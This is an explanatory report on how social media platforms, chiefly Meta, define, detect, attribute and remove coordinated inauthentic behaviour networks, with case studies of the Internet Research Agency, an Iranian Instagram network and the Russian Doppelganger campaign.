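# What platforms learned from fighting coordinated inauthentic behaviour

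## What coordinated inauthentic behaviour is and who polices it

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB, is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are, with fake accounts central to the effort. Meta, then called Facebook, brought the term into public use in 2018, and journalists and researchers now also use it. The term covers operations ranging from troll farms that work for governments to public relations firms that invent supporters for mayoral candidates.

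In a hypothetical case, a consultant wants voters in a river valley to oppose a planned dam. She opens Facebook accounts for three invented people: a nurse, a retired engineer and a student. She creates a Page called Valley Daily that resembles a local newspaper, and pays a vendor for forty more accounts to like and share its posts. This is an *influence operation*, an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics, and this one hides who is behind it. The consultant is the *operator*. The three invented people are *personas*, and every account, Page, group or website she controls is an *asset*. If a client is paying her, she is selling *influence-for-hire*.

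Facebook could find her by watching what the accounts do. Forty accounts that share the same link within a minute of one another produce a *behavioural signal*, which is evidence of coordination regardless of the posts' content. A phone or payment card shared by several accounts is a *technical indicator*, a trace of infrastructure that links assets. Removing the whole set at once is a *takedown*, and naming the consultant's firm as responsible, with a stated degree of confidence, is an *attribution*. She may well come back next month with new accounts, a *return* that platforms call recidivism.

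None of this depends on whether the dam is a bad idea. Valley Daily's articles could all be accurate, and a real nurse could post the same words as the fake one.

### Why Facebook judged behaviour and not content

Facebook came to this position largely because of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm in Saint Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. In September 2014, well before the 2016 US election, Twitter accounts run by the agency spread false reports of a chemical accident releasing toxic fumes in Louisiana, backed by fake videos, a dedicated website and warnings to take shelter. Local officials soon recognised the hoax, but platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm who had run the accounts (François, 2019, *Actors, Behaviors, Content*).

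Facebook's security team published its first long paper on the problem, *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), in April 2017. The team described "false amplifiers", inauthentic accounts that coordinate to manipulate political discussion, and said that Facebook detected them from the accounts' authenticity and behaviour without assessing what they published. Most of the false amplification the team had seen came from people running the accounts by hand, not from bots as was commonly believed. These people had the language skills and political knowledge to pass as locals.

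In September 2017, Facebook's chief security officer disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, affiliated with one another and probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos, 2017). The great majority of the ads mentioned neither the 2016 US presidential election nor a candidate. They were about race, immigration, gun rights and LGBT issues, and took positions across the political spectrum. *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) called the Internet Research Agency Kremlin-backed and described an effort to sow discord and influence the election result.

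Facebook estimated that 10 million Americans saw at least one of the IRA's ads. Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations* gives the company's estimate for everything the IRA's accounts published, which was as many as 126 million people. The IRA's most popular Facebook group, United Muslims of America, had more than 300,000 followers when Facebook shut it down. According to Good Morning America, Facebook's top lawyer put the total closer to 150 million with Instagram included, Twitter counted 2,752 IRA accounts, and Google found 18 YouTube channels connected to the Russian effort. The audience figures estimate how many people the material may have reached and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

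The IRA broke Facebook's rule against false identities. In *Hard Questions*, the company's public answers about the ads, Schrage (2017) conceded that most of them could have stayed up if authentic people had run them. A ban on falsehood would have missed most of the ads, since a slogan about gun rights is not false, and a ban on divisive messages would have silenced many real Americans. Schrage also rejected a ban on foreigners discussing another country's social issues, because organisations such as UNICEF and Oxfam do that every day. He said that Facebook would treat Americans who ran an operation like the IRA's the same way.

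The reasoning has held up fairly well. Nathaniel Gleicher, who led Facebook's work against these networks, wrote two years later that most of what they share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if it came from a real audience. The reasoning also suited Facebook, which could now remove a political network without judging its politics. But it also meant that the evidence for a removal was mostly in data that only Facebook could see.

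### What Meta's rule covers

Facebook used the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) in several removal announcements during 2018, one of which covered 559 Pages and 251 accounts that had broken its rules on spam and CIB. That December, Gleicher (2018) published a short explainer of the term. The definition settled over the next two years, and Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) gives it as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", built around fake accounts. The dam consultant meets every part of this definition, but she would not if she had published Valley Daily under her own name and asked real neighbours to share it.

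In 2019 the company separated the serious cases from the lesser ones and gave each its own penalty. Gleicher, in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, set out the scheme:

- Foreign or government interference covers foreign-led efforts to manipulate debate in another country, and operations that a government runs against its own citizens. Facebook removes every property connected to the operation and to the people and organisations behind it, and announces the removal at once.
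- For other domestic CIB, Facebook removes the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, real ones included, and normally describes the case in a periodic report. An organisation that exists mainly to run such campaigns loses access for good.
- Plain inauthentic behaviour, such as spam or fake engagement, does not have fake accounts at its core. The response ranges from a warning or reduced distribution to removal.

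The lesser category is mostly about money. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher described people around the world who used American political topics to draw visitors to websites full of ads or merchandise. An outside observer who sees only the posts can easily confuse these efforts with influence operations.

The networks in the top two categories are more varied than the Russian case suggests. Of the 17 that Facebook removed in December 2020, at least 12 targeted people in their operators' own country. Investigators linked one to a public relations agency in Curitiba, Brazil, and another to people associated with a Ukrainian political party, European Solidarity. They linked a third, which mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali, to people associated with the French military. Facebook announced the removal of this network on the same day as the removal of a Russian network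 whose main target was also the Central African Republic.

Meta has since rewritten the rule. The undated change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* preserves an earlier version that applied only to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" and that treated government interference as a separate category. The text in force in late 2026 drops both provisions. It defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behaviour in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Foreign interference is CIB whose operators are in a different country from their audience. Read literally, the new rule could cover a skilful network of scammers, and it no longer puts a government that deceives its own citizens in a more serious category than a private firm that deceives them. It is hard to tell how far Meta's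 practice has followed the new wording, because its security page still gives the older definition, including the reference to public debate.

### Real people who coordinate

If three hundred real opponents of the dam agreed in a chat group to post one slogan at eight in the evening, their behavioural signal would be much like that of the consultant's forty purchased accounts. Activists, political parties and pop fans do this openly all the time, and Meta's rule doesn't cover them because no fake account is central to the effort. The rule is harder to apply to mixed cases, such as a party whose genuine volunteers each run a spare account or two. No wording in Meta's change log specifies how many fakes make them "central". *Hoodwinked* (2020), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, called the policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery", and it remains unclear on this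 point.

Facebook has moved the boundary for real accounts once. Robertson reports in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that in 2021 the company extended its network-wide approach to groups of authentic users who break its other rules together. The dam's real opponents would still be safe, because agreeing on a slogan breaks no rule.

Twitter, now X, uses a broader term, "platform manipulation", for attempts to amplify or suppress information artificially or to disrupt other people's experience, even when the users are authentic. Three members of its staff, Patrick Conlon, William Nuland and Kanishk Karan, explained the approach in a collection of essays on investigative practice from Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Their main example was Venezuela, where organisations paid ordinary citizens to flood Twitter with pro-government messages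 from their own accounts. Meta's definition would be hard to apply to that case. But the three acknowledged that the wider definition had helped Twitter little. Suspending real accounts was "often too blunt an instrument", carried a high risk of silencing legitimate speech, and had not been shown to deter the practice over the long term.

Google uses the term "disinformation", which it defined in a 2019 white paper quoted by François as deliberate deception that takes advantage of the open web's speed, reach and tools. This definition requires an intention to deceive, but not a network or a fake account. One operation can therefore break a different rule on each platform, so comparing the companies' removal counts calls for caution.

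### Two frameworks for describing an operation

Camille François, then chief innovation officer at the network-analysis firm Graphika, proposed the most widely used framework for these differences, which separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. An actor case depends on who is speaking, as when Russian military intelligence invented a hacker called Guccifer 2.0. Behaviour means the techniques, from bot armies to paid engagement, that let a few people pass for many. Content is the message itself, which a platform may object to no matter who posts it, as Pinterest does with false cures for terminal illnesses. François observed that the American public had mostly worried about actors, the technology industry about behaviour, and governments about content, which partly explains why they so often misunderstand one another.

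Most real operations involve more than one kind of abuse. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it had acted on behaviour alone. Later analysis of the same material found hate speech and doctored photographs that put politicians in wheelchairs to raise doubts about their health.

Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed adding distribution, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) added degree and effect. Effect is the hardest of these to assess, because an investigator who has just found a network can rarely say whether it changed anything, but still has to decide how urgently to act.

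Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at Graphika, designed the Breakout Scale for that moment. *The Breakout Scale* (2020) sorts operations by how far their material has spread beyond where they planted it. The examples here come mostly from his later essay in the collection by Jackson and colleagues.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another while everybody else ignores them |
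| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites and forums, usually to no response |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts in late 2020 |
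| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two IRA tweets about Starbucks hiring refugees |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or leading politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | A policy response or other real-world action, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

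The dam campaign would begin in Category One and jump to Four if a regional newspaper quoted the nurse. An operation's category can change over time. Spamouflage spent nearly all its time in Category Two, but one of its videos about the coronavirus reached Five when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo also used the scale to decide when to publish. He advised telling the platforms about a Category Three operation before telling the public, since press coverage could lift it to Four.

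The scale measures potential impact, on the principle that an operation cannot influence people who never see it. It works well for campaigns that seek a large audience but poorly when a persona befriends a few dozen people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, raises this objection and proposes measures that also account for integration into communities and one-to-one conversations between people and AI systems.

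### Who does the policing

Within a platform, automated systems remove fake accounts in bulk, most of them ordinary spam, while a small team of investigators traces particular networks by hand. In 2017 reporters asked Facebook why it had disabled tens of thousands of accounts in France but only hundreds in the United States. Schrage replied that the French figure came from the automated systems and covered all kinds of fake accounts, whereas specialists had traced the 470 Russian accounts and Pages as a single organised threat. People still confuse the two kinds of count. Meta's total of more than 200 covert networks reported since 2017 counts networks that investigators traced, and it includes espionage and harassment as well as influence operations.

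Outsiders supply many of the leads. Facebook found at least 10 of the 17 networks in its December 2020 report through work with external partners or through published reporting, including articles by local journalists in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan and findings from the security company FireEye. Academic groups and think tanks also look for such networks, using whatever data they can get. Governments contribute intelligence that no company has. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, American agencies gave technology firms information about manipulative actors and took their own steps to disrupt those actors. Governments also run some of the operations, as the French case shows.

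In 2024, AI companies also began to report on influence operators among their own users. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its Claude model to run fake personas promoting political narratives for paying clients. An AI company can read what an operator asks for, sometimes before any post exists, but it usually cannot see the accounts that publish the result or the people who read it. A social media platform sees the accounts, the audience and often the devices behind them, but has to infer the rest.

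## How platforms investigate and remove a network

Suppose a reporter in the dam consultant's valley finds that no local hospital has heard of the nurse, and sends Facebook a link to her profile. An investigator would leave the profile up at first, rather than immediately delete it for using a false identity, and look for whatever else the same person controls. Platforms then usually map the network, attribute it, remove it, block its return and publish the case, although attribution may come late or never.

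### From the first lead to the public report

Facebook normally mentions how a case began when it announces a removal. ISD reviewed the announcements from July 2018 to July 2020, when Facebook removed 78 networks containing 23,608 assets. Facebook credited 25 of the discoveries to continuing investigations or links to assets it had already removed, 24 to general monitoring by its internal teams and ten to election monitoring. Outside tips prompted or helped 29 removals. Journalism and other public reporting contributed to 12 of these; researchers, civil society groups and security firms to another 12; other platforms to three; and law enforcement to two.

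ISD's summary gives the outside share as "almost a third", but 29 of 78 is 37%. Some announcements named several sources, and many didn't make clear whether a tip had started the investigation or only added to it. So the figures can't show how many networks Facebook would have found by itself.

AI companies now supply leads too. OpenAI pointed Meta to a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Meta's August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes the case.

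An investigator expands a lead by looking for accounts that have something in common with it. In the dam case, a shared phone could connect the nurse to the other personas and their Page, and the Page could then lead the investigator to the forty purchased accounts that like its posts. When operators keep their devices and connections separate, the investigator has to rely more on behavioural signals.

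Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes such signals in Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). In August 2019 Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts it had linked to the Chinese government. The accounts' profiles listed locations around the world, but their posting times matched working hours in Beijing. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before they switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis's team inferred that a proxy for the government had bought these accounts from spammers. Twitter had already identified the 940 accounts, so the analysis confirmed coordination within a known set. It doesn't show how many innocent accounts across Twitter would match the same patterns.

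Attribution means working out who ran the accounts and who paid or ordered them to do it. Investigators can seldom tell either from an internet address, because operators use commercial servers and hijacked computers that belong to innocent people. Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, made this point in a 2018 post that ISD quotes. Facebook weighs four kinds of evidence: political motive, signs of coordination, the operators' methods and technical forensics. Motive alone proves little, because the consultant's client has the same motive as every real opponent of the dam.

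Platforms' conclusions about who is behind a network vary in certainty. Meta's March *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributed one network "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, and another to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. In August, Meta judged that a network run from Israel was probably an influence-for-hire operation serving several clients, but did not name the firm or its clients.

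All this takes time. The Twitter investigators Conlon, Nuland and Karan argued that when an operation floods a hashtag for a few days and then vanishes, confident attribution should not take precedence over stopping the abuse. In such cases they would accept weaker evidence, such as accounts that registered or posted at the same moment, instead of a technical link to a known group.

Once investigators have mapped the network, the platform removes it all at once. Deleting accounts one at a time would show the operator which ones investigators had noticed and let the operator rebuild the network from the rest. The drawback is that the network may keep running while investigators map it. Outside researchers sometimes get the material before the public does. Facebook shared data ahead of removals with a few partners, including Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.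 In June 2020 Twitter gave ASPI nine days to analyse more than 30 gigabytes of data from 23,750 accounts.

After the removal, Meta uses automated and manual checks to find new assets connected to the old ones. It also publishes the case and shares some of the technical indicators with other defenders. Meta's list of these publications begins with the September 2017 disclosure about Russian ads. Meta moved from posts about single cases to monthly reports in 2020, quarterly reports in 2022 and half-yearly reports by the end of 2025. The March 2026 report covers networks that Meta removed between October and December.

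### The Online Operations Kill Chain

In computer security, a *kill chain* is the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete, laid out so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. Security teams already had separate kill chains for hacking, fraud and influence operations. Real operations often mix these, as Russian military intelligence did in 2016 when it hacked the Clinton campaign and leaked the emails through invented personas. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed one chain for all these kinds of abuse. Nimmo had by then moved from Graphika to Meta, and he and Hutchins built the model from cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle.

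| Phase | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Obtains accounts, websites, payment methods or premises | The Internet Research Agency rented offices in Saint Petersburg and bought bank account numbers |
| 2. Disguising assets | Makes the assets look authentic | An Iranian espionage group ran personas that included recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor |
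| 3. Gathering information | Studies targets and audiences | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Organises people and automation | An anti-vaccine network in France and Italy trained recruits on Telegram |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Tries variations to see which ones the platform catches | Russian military intelligence sent test phishing emails in 2016 |
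| 6. Evading detection | Repeatedly alters content or connections to avoid removal | The anti-vaccine network changed the spelling of its key word |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posts without trying to reach anyone in particular | Secondary Infektion put a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Puts material in front of a chosen audience | An Iranian operation used hashtags from the Scottish independence movement |
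| 9. Compromising assets | Takes over other people's accounts or data | The Ghostwriter operation used hacked email to get into social media accounts |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Tries to survive removal or exposure | After losing about 100 Instagram accounts in 2018, the Internet Research Agency falsely claimed to have already thrown the US midterms |

Most earlier kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins start theirs earlier because someone who wants to study targets on a social network usually needs an account first, and probably a disguise for it. Starting there also directs investigators to look for accounts that have not yet posted, when removing them can keep their content from reaching an audience. The chain includes only behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, and leaves out the operator's strategic goals.

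Few operations pass through every phase. PeaceData, a news website that the Internet Research Agency set up in 2020, hired real freelance writers and promoted its articles in sympathetic Facebook groups. Nimmo and Hutchins found activity in seven of the ten phases, but no evidence of hacking or indiscriminate posting.

Nimmo and Hutchins also needed a rule for when a persistent operator has started a new operation, since the end of one often overlaps with the start of the next. They count an operation as new if it changes most of its procedures in the first two phases, acquiring and disguising assets. A harassment network that returns on the same internet addresses with the same branding therefore counts as the same operation. People associated with the Internet Research Agency who began working from Ghana in 2020 had started a new one, because they had new premises, new accounts and a fake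 local charity as cover. Nimmo and Hutchins admit that any such rule is largely arbitrary, and the rule a company chooses affects how many networks it can say it has removed.

The kill chain is a way of recording and comparing cases. Nimmo and Hutchins applied it to three well-documented operations but did not test whether teams that use it catch networks sooner.

### An Iranian network on Instagram

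In March 2026, Meta used the chain to describe a network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages that it had removed in the last quarter of 2025. The operators were in Iran and mainly targeted English speakers in the United States. A smaller, earlier part of the network had targeted Arabic speakers in Iraq.

Meta believes that the operation began on X in 2024, before it reached Instagram, with dozens of fake American personas sharing one another's posts. As the operators acquired assets on Meta's platforms, they took technical precautions to hide their location. Investigators used the remaining infrastructure traces together with the accounts' shared behaviour to connect the accounts to one another and to individuals in Iran, but Meta did not name an organisation.

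The operators ran two tiers of fake accounts. A core of "creator" accounts each had a job, interests, a backstory and several AI-generated portraits. One claimed to be an American political scientist with a doctorate, another campaigned for women's rights, and a third drew satirical cartoons and was supposedly Albanian. A larger ring of "amplifiers" had much less detailed identities and existed to like, share and comment on the creators' posts. The operators also built media brands, including Insighted 360, and mixed political posts with general news.

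For targeted engagement, the creators relied heavily on resharing posts from prominent, real pro-Palestinian accounts. They added captions and tagged the original posters, probably hoping that some would repost them. The amplifiers then made these posts look popular.

The operators tried to return soon after the removal but took far less care. The new accounts had barely developed personas and did almost nothing but comment. Some joined conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed nearly silent, perhaps as a reserve. Automated systems removed some of the new accounts, and investigators removed the rest.

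Meta says it caught the network early, before it had built a real audience. That fits the negligible engagement it reports from authentic communities, but about 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Both can be true if most of those followers were fake, bought or inattentive, and Meta does not say which. It is also unclear how Meta found the network. One passage credits automated systems, and another credits an internal investigation into suspected CIB in the region. Both probably played a part, but outsiders cannot tell which signal came first, the detail other platforms would most want to know.

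### Two systems that scaled differently

Facebook removed more than 3.2 billion fake accounts between April and September 2019, according to figures that ISD collected. About 1.6 billion people used Facebook on an average day in that period, so most of the fakes presumably existed only briefly. No team of investigators could handle that many accounts, but automated systems can because they work without identifying an account's owner or what the owner wants.

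Platforms can also catch accounts before any operation uses them. In August 2026 Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which somebody was probably storing until they looked old enough to be worth more. Meta treated this as a fraud case, but influence operators also buy accounts from this trade. A network that worked from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, appears to have obtained some of its profiles from account farms.

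Expert investigators have continued to handle tens of networks a year. ISD's 78 networks in two years average 39 a year, and Meta's total of just over 200 by the end of 2022 implies nearly the same rate. The March 2026 report describes six networks from one quarter, and the August report about a dozen, mostly from half a year. Each case needs people who know the language and politics involved, and a company can't train many of them quickly.

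Investigators can turn what they learn from one network into a rule that applies to all accounts. In a hypothetical case from Nimmo and Hutchins, an operation registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them faces from a particular image generator and then posts links to state media. Investigators check their records of other operations. If the same kind of face turns up in espionage, harassment and spam networks but the email provider does not, they work first on detecting the faces. A rule that looks for the email provider and the face together could catch this operator's next accounts before they post. The rule uses both features because many honest people have an unusual email address.

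The best figures on turning manual investigations into automated removal come from Meta's work against drug cartels and traffickers. Its experts study a criminal network by hand, then build automated "pipelines" that find and remove similar accounts. In 2025, for the first time, these pipelines removed more users than the manual operations they were based on. One pipeline, which targets drug-related scams, launched in the last quarter of 2025 and had acted on about 156,000 accounts and other items by the March report.

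Meta gives no comparable number for CIB. It says it uses the behaviour investigators observe to refine its automated detection, and builds specific defences against persistent campaigns such as Russia's Doppelganger. Turning investigators' findings into automated detection may well be harder for influence operations than for drug sales, because a drug seller has to advertise something customers will recognise, while a persona can spend months posting ordinary opinions.

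### The record since 2017

Meta has published comparable cumulative figures twice, in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) and in the August 2026 report.

| | By December 2022 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks removed | More than 200 | "Hundreds" |
| Countries of origin | 68 | 81 |
| Countries targeted | More than 100 | At least 135 |
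| Main sources | Russia 34, Iran 29, Mexico 13 | Russia 53, Iran 41, China 14 |
| Most frequent targets | United States, Ukraine, United Kingdom | United States, Ukraine, France |

Counting networks gives equal weight to operations that differ greatly in size and spending. The smallest network Meta had found by 2022 had three accounts. The largest of the 78 networks ISD counted came from Indonesia and had 1,995 assets, but its operators had spent $4 on ads. Another of the 78 had 23 assets, and its operators had spent about $1.16 million on ads.

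Two-thirds of the networks that Meta removed up to 2022 aimed wholly or partly at people in their operators' own country. In Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, the share was around 90%. Marketing firms were behind many of the Mexican networks, and sometimes one network supported two rivals for the same post. Domestic targeting was rarer in the 2026 reports. Of the six networks in the March report, only the Pakistani military's targeted its own country, and none in the August report was mainly domestic.

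Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the change. Domestic operators may have become rarer or better at hiding, or Meta may have put less effort into finding them. The published record fits any of these explanations.

### Why removed networks are a biased sample

Takedown reports list only the networks that the company caught. Without knowing how many were active, researchers cannot calculate a miss rate. If Meta removes 300 networks, it could be finding nearly all active networks or only one in ten.

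The problem affects conclusions about methods as well as totals. In August 2026 Meta judged that behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI, noting that it had identified the removed networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. But any operation that produced no such signals would be missing from this evidence, so Meta could have made the same argument even if half of all operations were escaping detection. The removals do show that a network that uses AI can still be detected.

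ISD saw a similar bias in the geography of takedowns. Russia and Iran topped its list in 2020, as they still do in Meta's, but platforms, journalists and governments also scrutinise both countries unusually closely. ISD warned that Facebook might be "finding what it looks for". Meta's count of 53 Russian networks reflects both how active Russian operators are and how many people are searching for them. An active troll farm could go undetected in a country whose language few investigators read and whose government has no dispute with the United States.

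The best evidence that this happens comes from Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook for nearly three years until the company fired her in 2020. She looked for political networks in her spare time, not as part of her job. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo to the company's internal forum, and she later described her findings in an Associated Press interview, *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021).

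In Honduras, Sophie Zhang found what she called "literal bots" and a troll farm that an employee of President Juan Orlando Hernández was running openly. She took the case to her manager, her manager's manager, the threat intelligence team and several others. She said everyone agreed that it was bad, but they could not agree whose job it was. *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament* (Hendrix, 2021) is a transcript of the evidence she gave to a parliamentary committee that October. According to a news report carried by Storyfa, she told the committee that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the campaign.

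Honduras is one of four countries covered by a July 2019 post in Meta's list of takedowns. According to Zhang's timeline, people at the company had known about the network since the previous summer. Takedown reports normally give the date of the removal but not of the first warning, so a reader of the list would have had no reason to suspect a delay. The delay had little to do with detection, since Zhang, a data scientist at the company, had found the network in her spare time.

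The Azerbaijan case took even longer. Zhang wrote in the memo that the ruling party used thousands of inauthentic assets to harass the opposition, and that Facebook began to look into it a year after she reported it. Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) recounts a *Guardian* investigation of 25 countries that found Facebook gave priority to cases that attracted international media attention or affected the United States and its adversaries. Zhang similarly said that most takedowns in small countries began with a complaint from outside, and that in Honduras "no one outside the company was complaining". ISD found that outsiders contributed to 37% of all removals, but it did not break down the sources of tips by country, so its figure doesn't contradict her claim about small countries.

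Facebook did not dispute the facts of Zhang's story. It said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with her account of its priorities, and that its specialised teams had removed more than 150 networks, around half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook ignored those regions altogether, but it leaves open how long the networks had been running and how many others were waiting for someone to take responsibility. Zhang is one former employee describing cases that she fought over herself, so her account can't show how common such delays were, but it does give details of specific cases and delays that Facebook's total does not.

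Another internal document concerns the United States, where Facebook lacked neither staff nor outside pressure. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at the company, wrote a report on Pages that troll farms in Eastern Europe were running for American audiences. MIT Technology Review obtained the report and described it two years later. The troll farms ran Facebook's most popular Pages for Christian and Black American content, and their network reached 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people had never followed any of the Pages. Facebook's recommendation system had put the posts in their feeds because similar material was already popular.

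Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) quotes Allen's complaint that the company had "not fundamentally changed" the way its platform worked. Facebook replied that it had already been investigating the matter when he wrote his report, and had since set up teams and policies to deal with such networks. But removing networks does not change a recommendation system that will give the next troll farm the same audience.

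Many of these Pages may not have qualified as CIB, because a troll farm that wants advertising money falls under Meta's lesser rules on spam and inauthentic behaviour. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 deceptive networks that Meta had identified as targeting Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Only 13 were CIB. The other 36, almost three-quarters of the total, were after money and so are missing from the CIB record for that period.

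The 49 networks together reached at least 37 million American Facebook users in nearly eight months, far fewer than the 140 million a month in Allen's report. Facebook may have dealt with the worst of the troll farms between the two measurements, as its reply implies. But Appel and colleagues could measure only networks that Meta had identified, so their figure is a minimum, and unidentified networks may account for part of the gap.

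## How long-running operations adapted to removal

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign to weaken Western support for Ukraine, has stayed in the public record since 2022, although most operations drop out of it once a platform removes them. Meta had published ten updates on it by February 2025, and independent researchers had archived thousands of its ads. In 2024 an anonymous source leaked more than 3,000 files from one of its contractors, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations firm. The leak is especially useful because platforms can see operators change their methods but usually have to guess why.

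The campaign began in May 2022 and takes its name from its copies of real news websites. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, counted more than 60 of them, including imitations of *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. The operators wrote original articles for these sites and promoted them through ads and fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and elsewhere. Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts, Pages and ads before the company began investigating. The websites were harder to deal with, because Meta could stop its users from sharing a link but could not take a site offline. As it blocked the domains, the operators set up new ones. In December 2022, Meta attributed the network to SDA and a second Russian firm, Structura National Technologies.

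The operators have since changed their approach on Meta's apps several more times. There is good evidence about what caused some of these changes, but almost none for others.

| When | What the operators changed | What came before | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Sent readers through redirects and filtered them by location | Meta had blocked more than 2,000 domains by August 2023 | Inferred from the sequence |
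| During 2024 | Stopped linking to websites, tried again, then settled on images without links | Meta blocked links and rejected ads | Partly shown, in SDA's own minutes |
| Mid-November 2024 | Stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland | US sanctions and domain seizures in September, then the US election | Unclear |
| Late January 2026 | Stopped for more than a month | Nothing that Meta has identified | None |
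| March 2026 | Returned with ads aimed at Hungary | An approaching Hungarian election | Inferred from timing, and probably unrelated to removals |
| First half of 2026 | Ran smaller campaigns in Armenia, Moldova and the United States | Years of removals | Inferred, with some evidence against it |

### From fake newspapers to pictures without links

Once Meta had blocked the fake newspapers' web addresses, the operators advertised unrelated addresses that redirected visitors to the fake sites. They also filtered visitors by country, so a reader in Germany would reach the fake article, while anyone elsewhere saw a page of nonsense.

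*Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's forensic research group DFRLab, describes landing pages that the operation disguised with AI-generated gibberish, much of it built on a single sentence pattern. DFRLab researchers searched for that pattern and found more of the operation's pages.

By the summer of 2024, the ads themselves often had nothing to do with politics. Meta describes one that offered Germans cheap recipes. Its link led to a fake *Cosmopolitan* article blaming the war in Ukraine for food prices. The operators made many mistakes with this more complicated system, and often told people to click on a link they had forgotten to include.

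The operators stopped trying to share links on Meta's apps in April 2024, then resumed at a much lower rate after May. By the end of the year they had stopped again. They still ran a large volume of ads that Meta calls "memes to nowhere", images with a few words of text and no link, often posted from hijacked Pages in unrelated countries.

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) compares the leaked SDA files with archived Facebook ads. According to minutes from 24 June 2024, SDA staff believed that Facebook had completely disabled political advertising. Germany was closed to them, but "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using images without links, photographs of celebrities and harmless subjects such as cats, and wanted to work out how much politics an ad could contain.

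Bouchaud and colleagues know of no such ban in those countries. SDA's staff had apparently mistaken better enforcement for a new rule. The minutes are the most direct evidence available that blocking pushed the operators towards pictures without links. But they don't cover the start of the change, because according to Meta the operators had first stopped including links two months earlier.

A comparison between platforms also suggests that the operators were adapting to removal. Meta noted in August 2024 that many of the changes appeared mainly on its apps, while elsewhere the operators still posted direct links, readable text and undamaged images. Sanctions or new orders from Moscow would presumably have affected their work on every platform. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that X had not responded consistently to reports about the campaign and that the campaign's posts were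 still available there. The operators therefore had less reason to change their methods on X.

Meta's blocking was probably the main cause of the changes on its apps. In a press briefing reported by CyberScoop, Meta's head of threat investigations, Mike Dvilyanski, also credited two years of scrutiny by governments and researchers.

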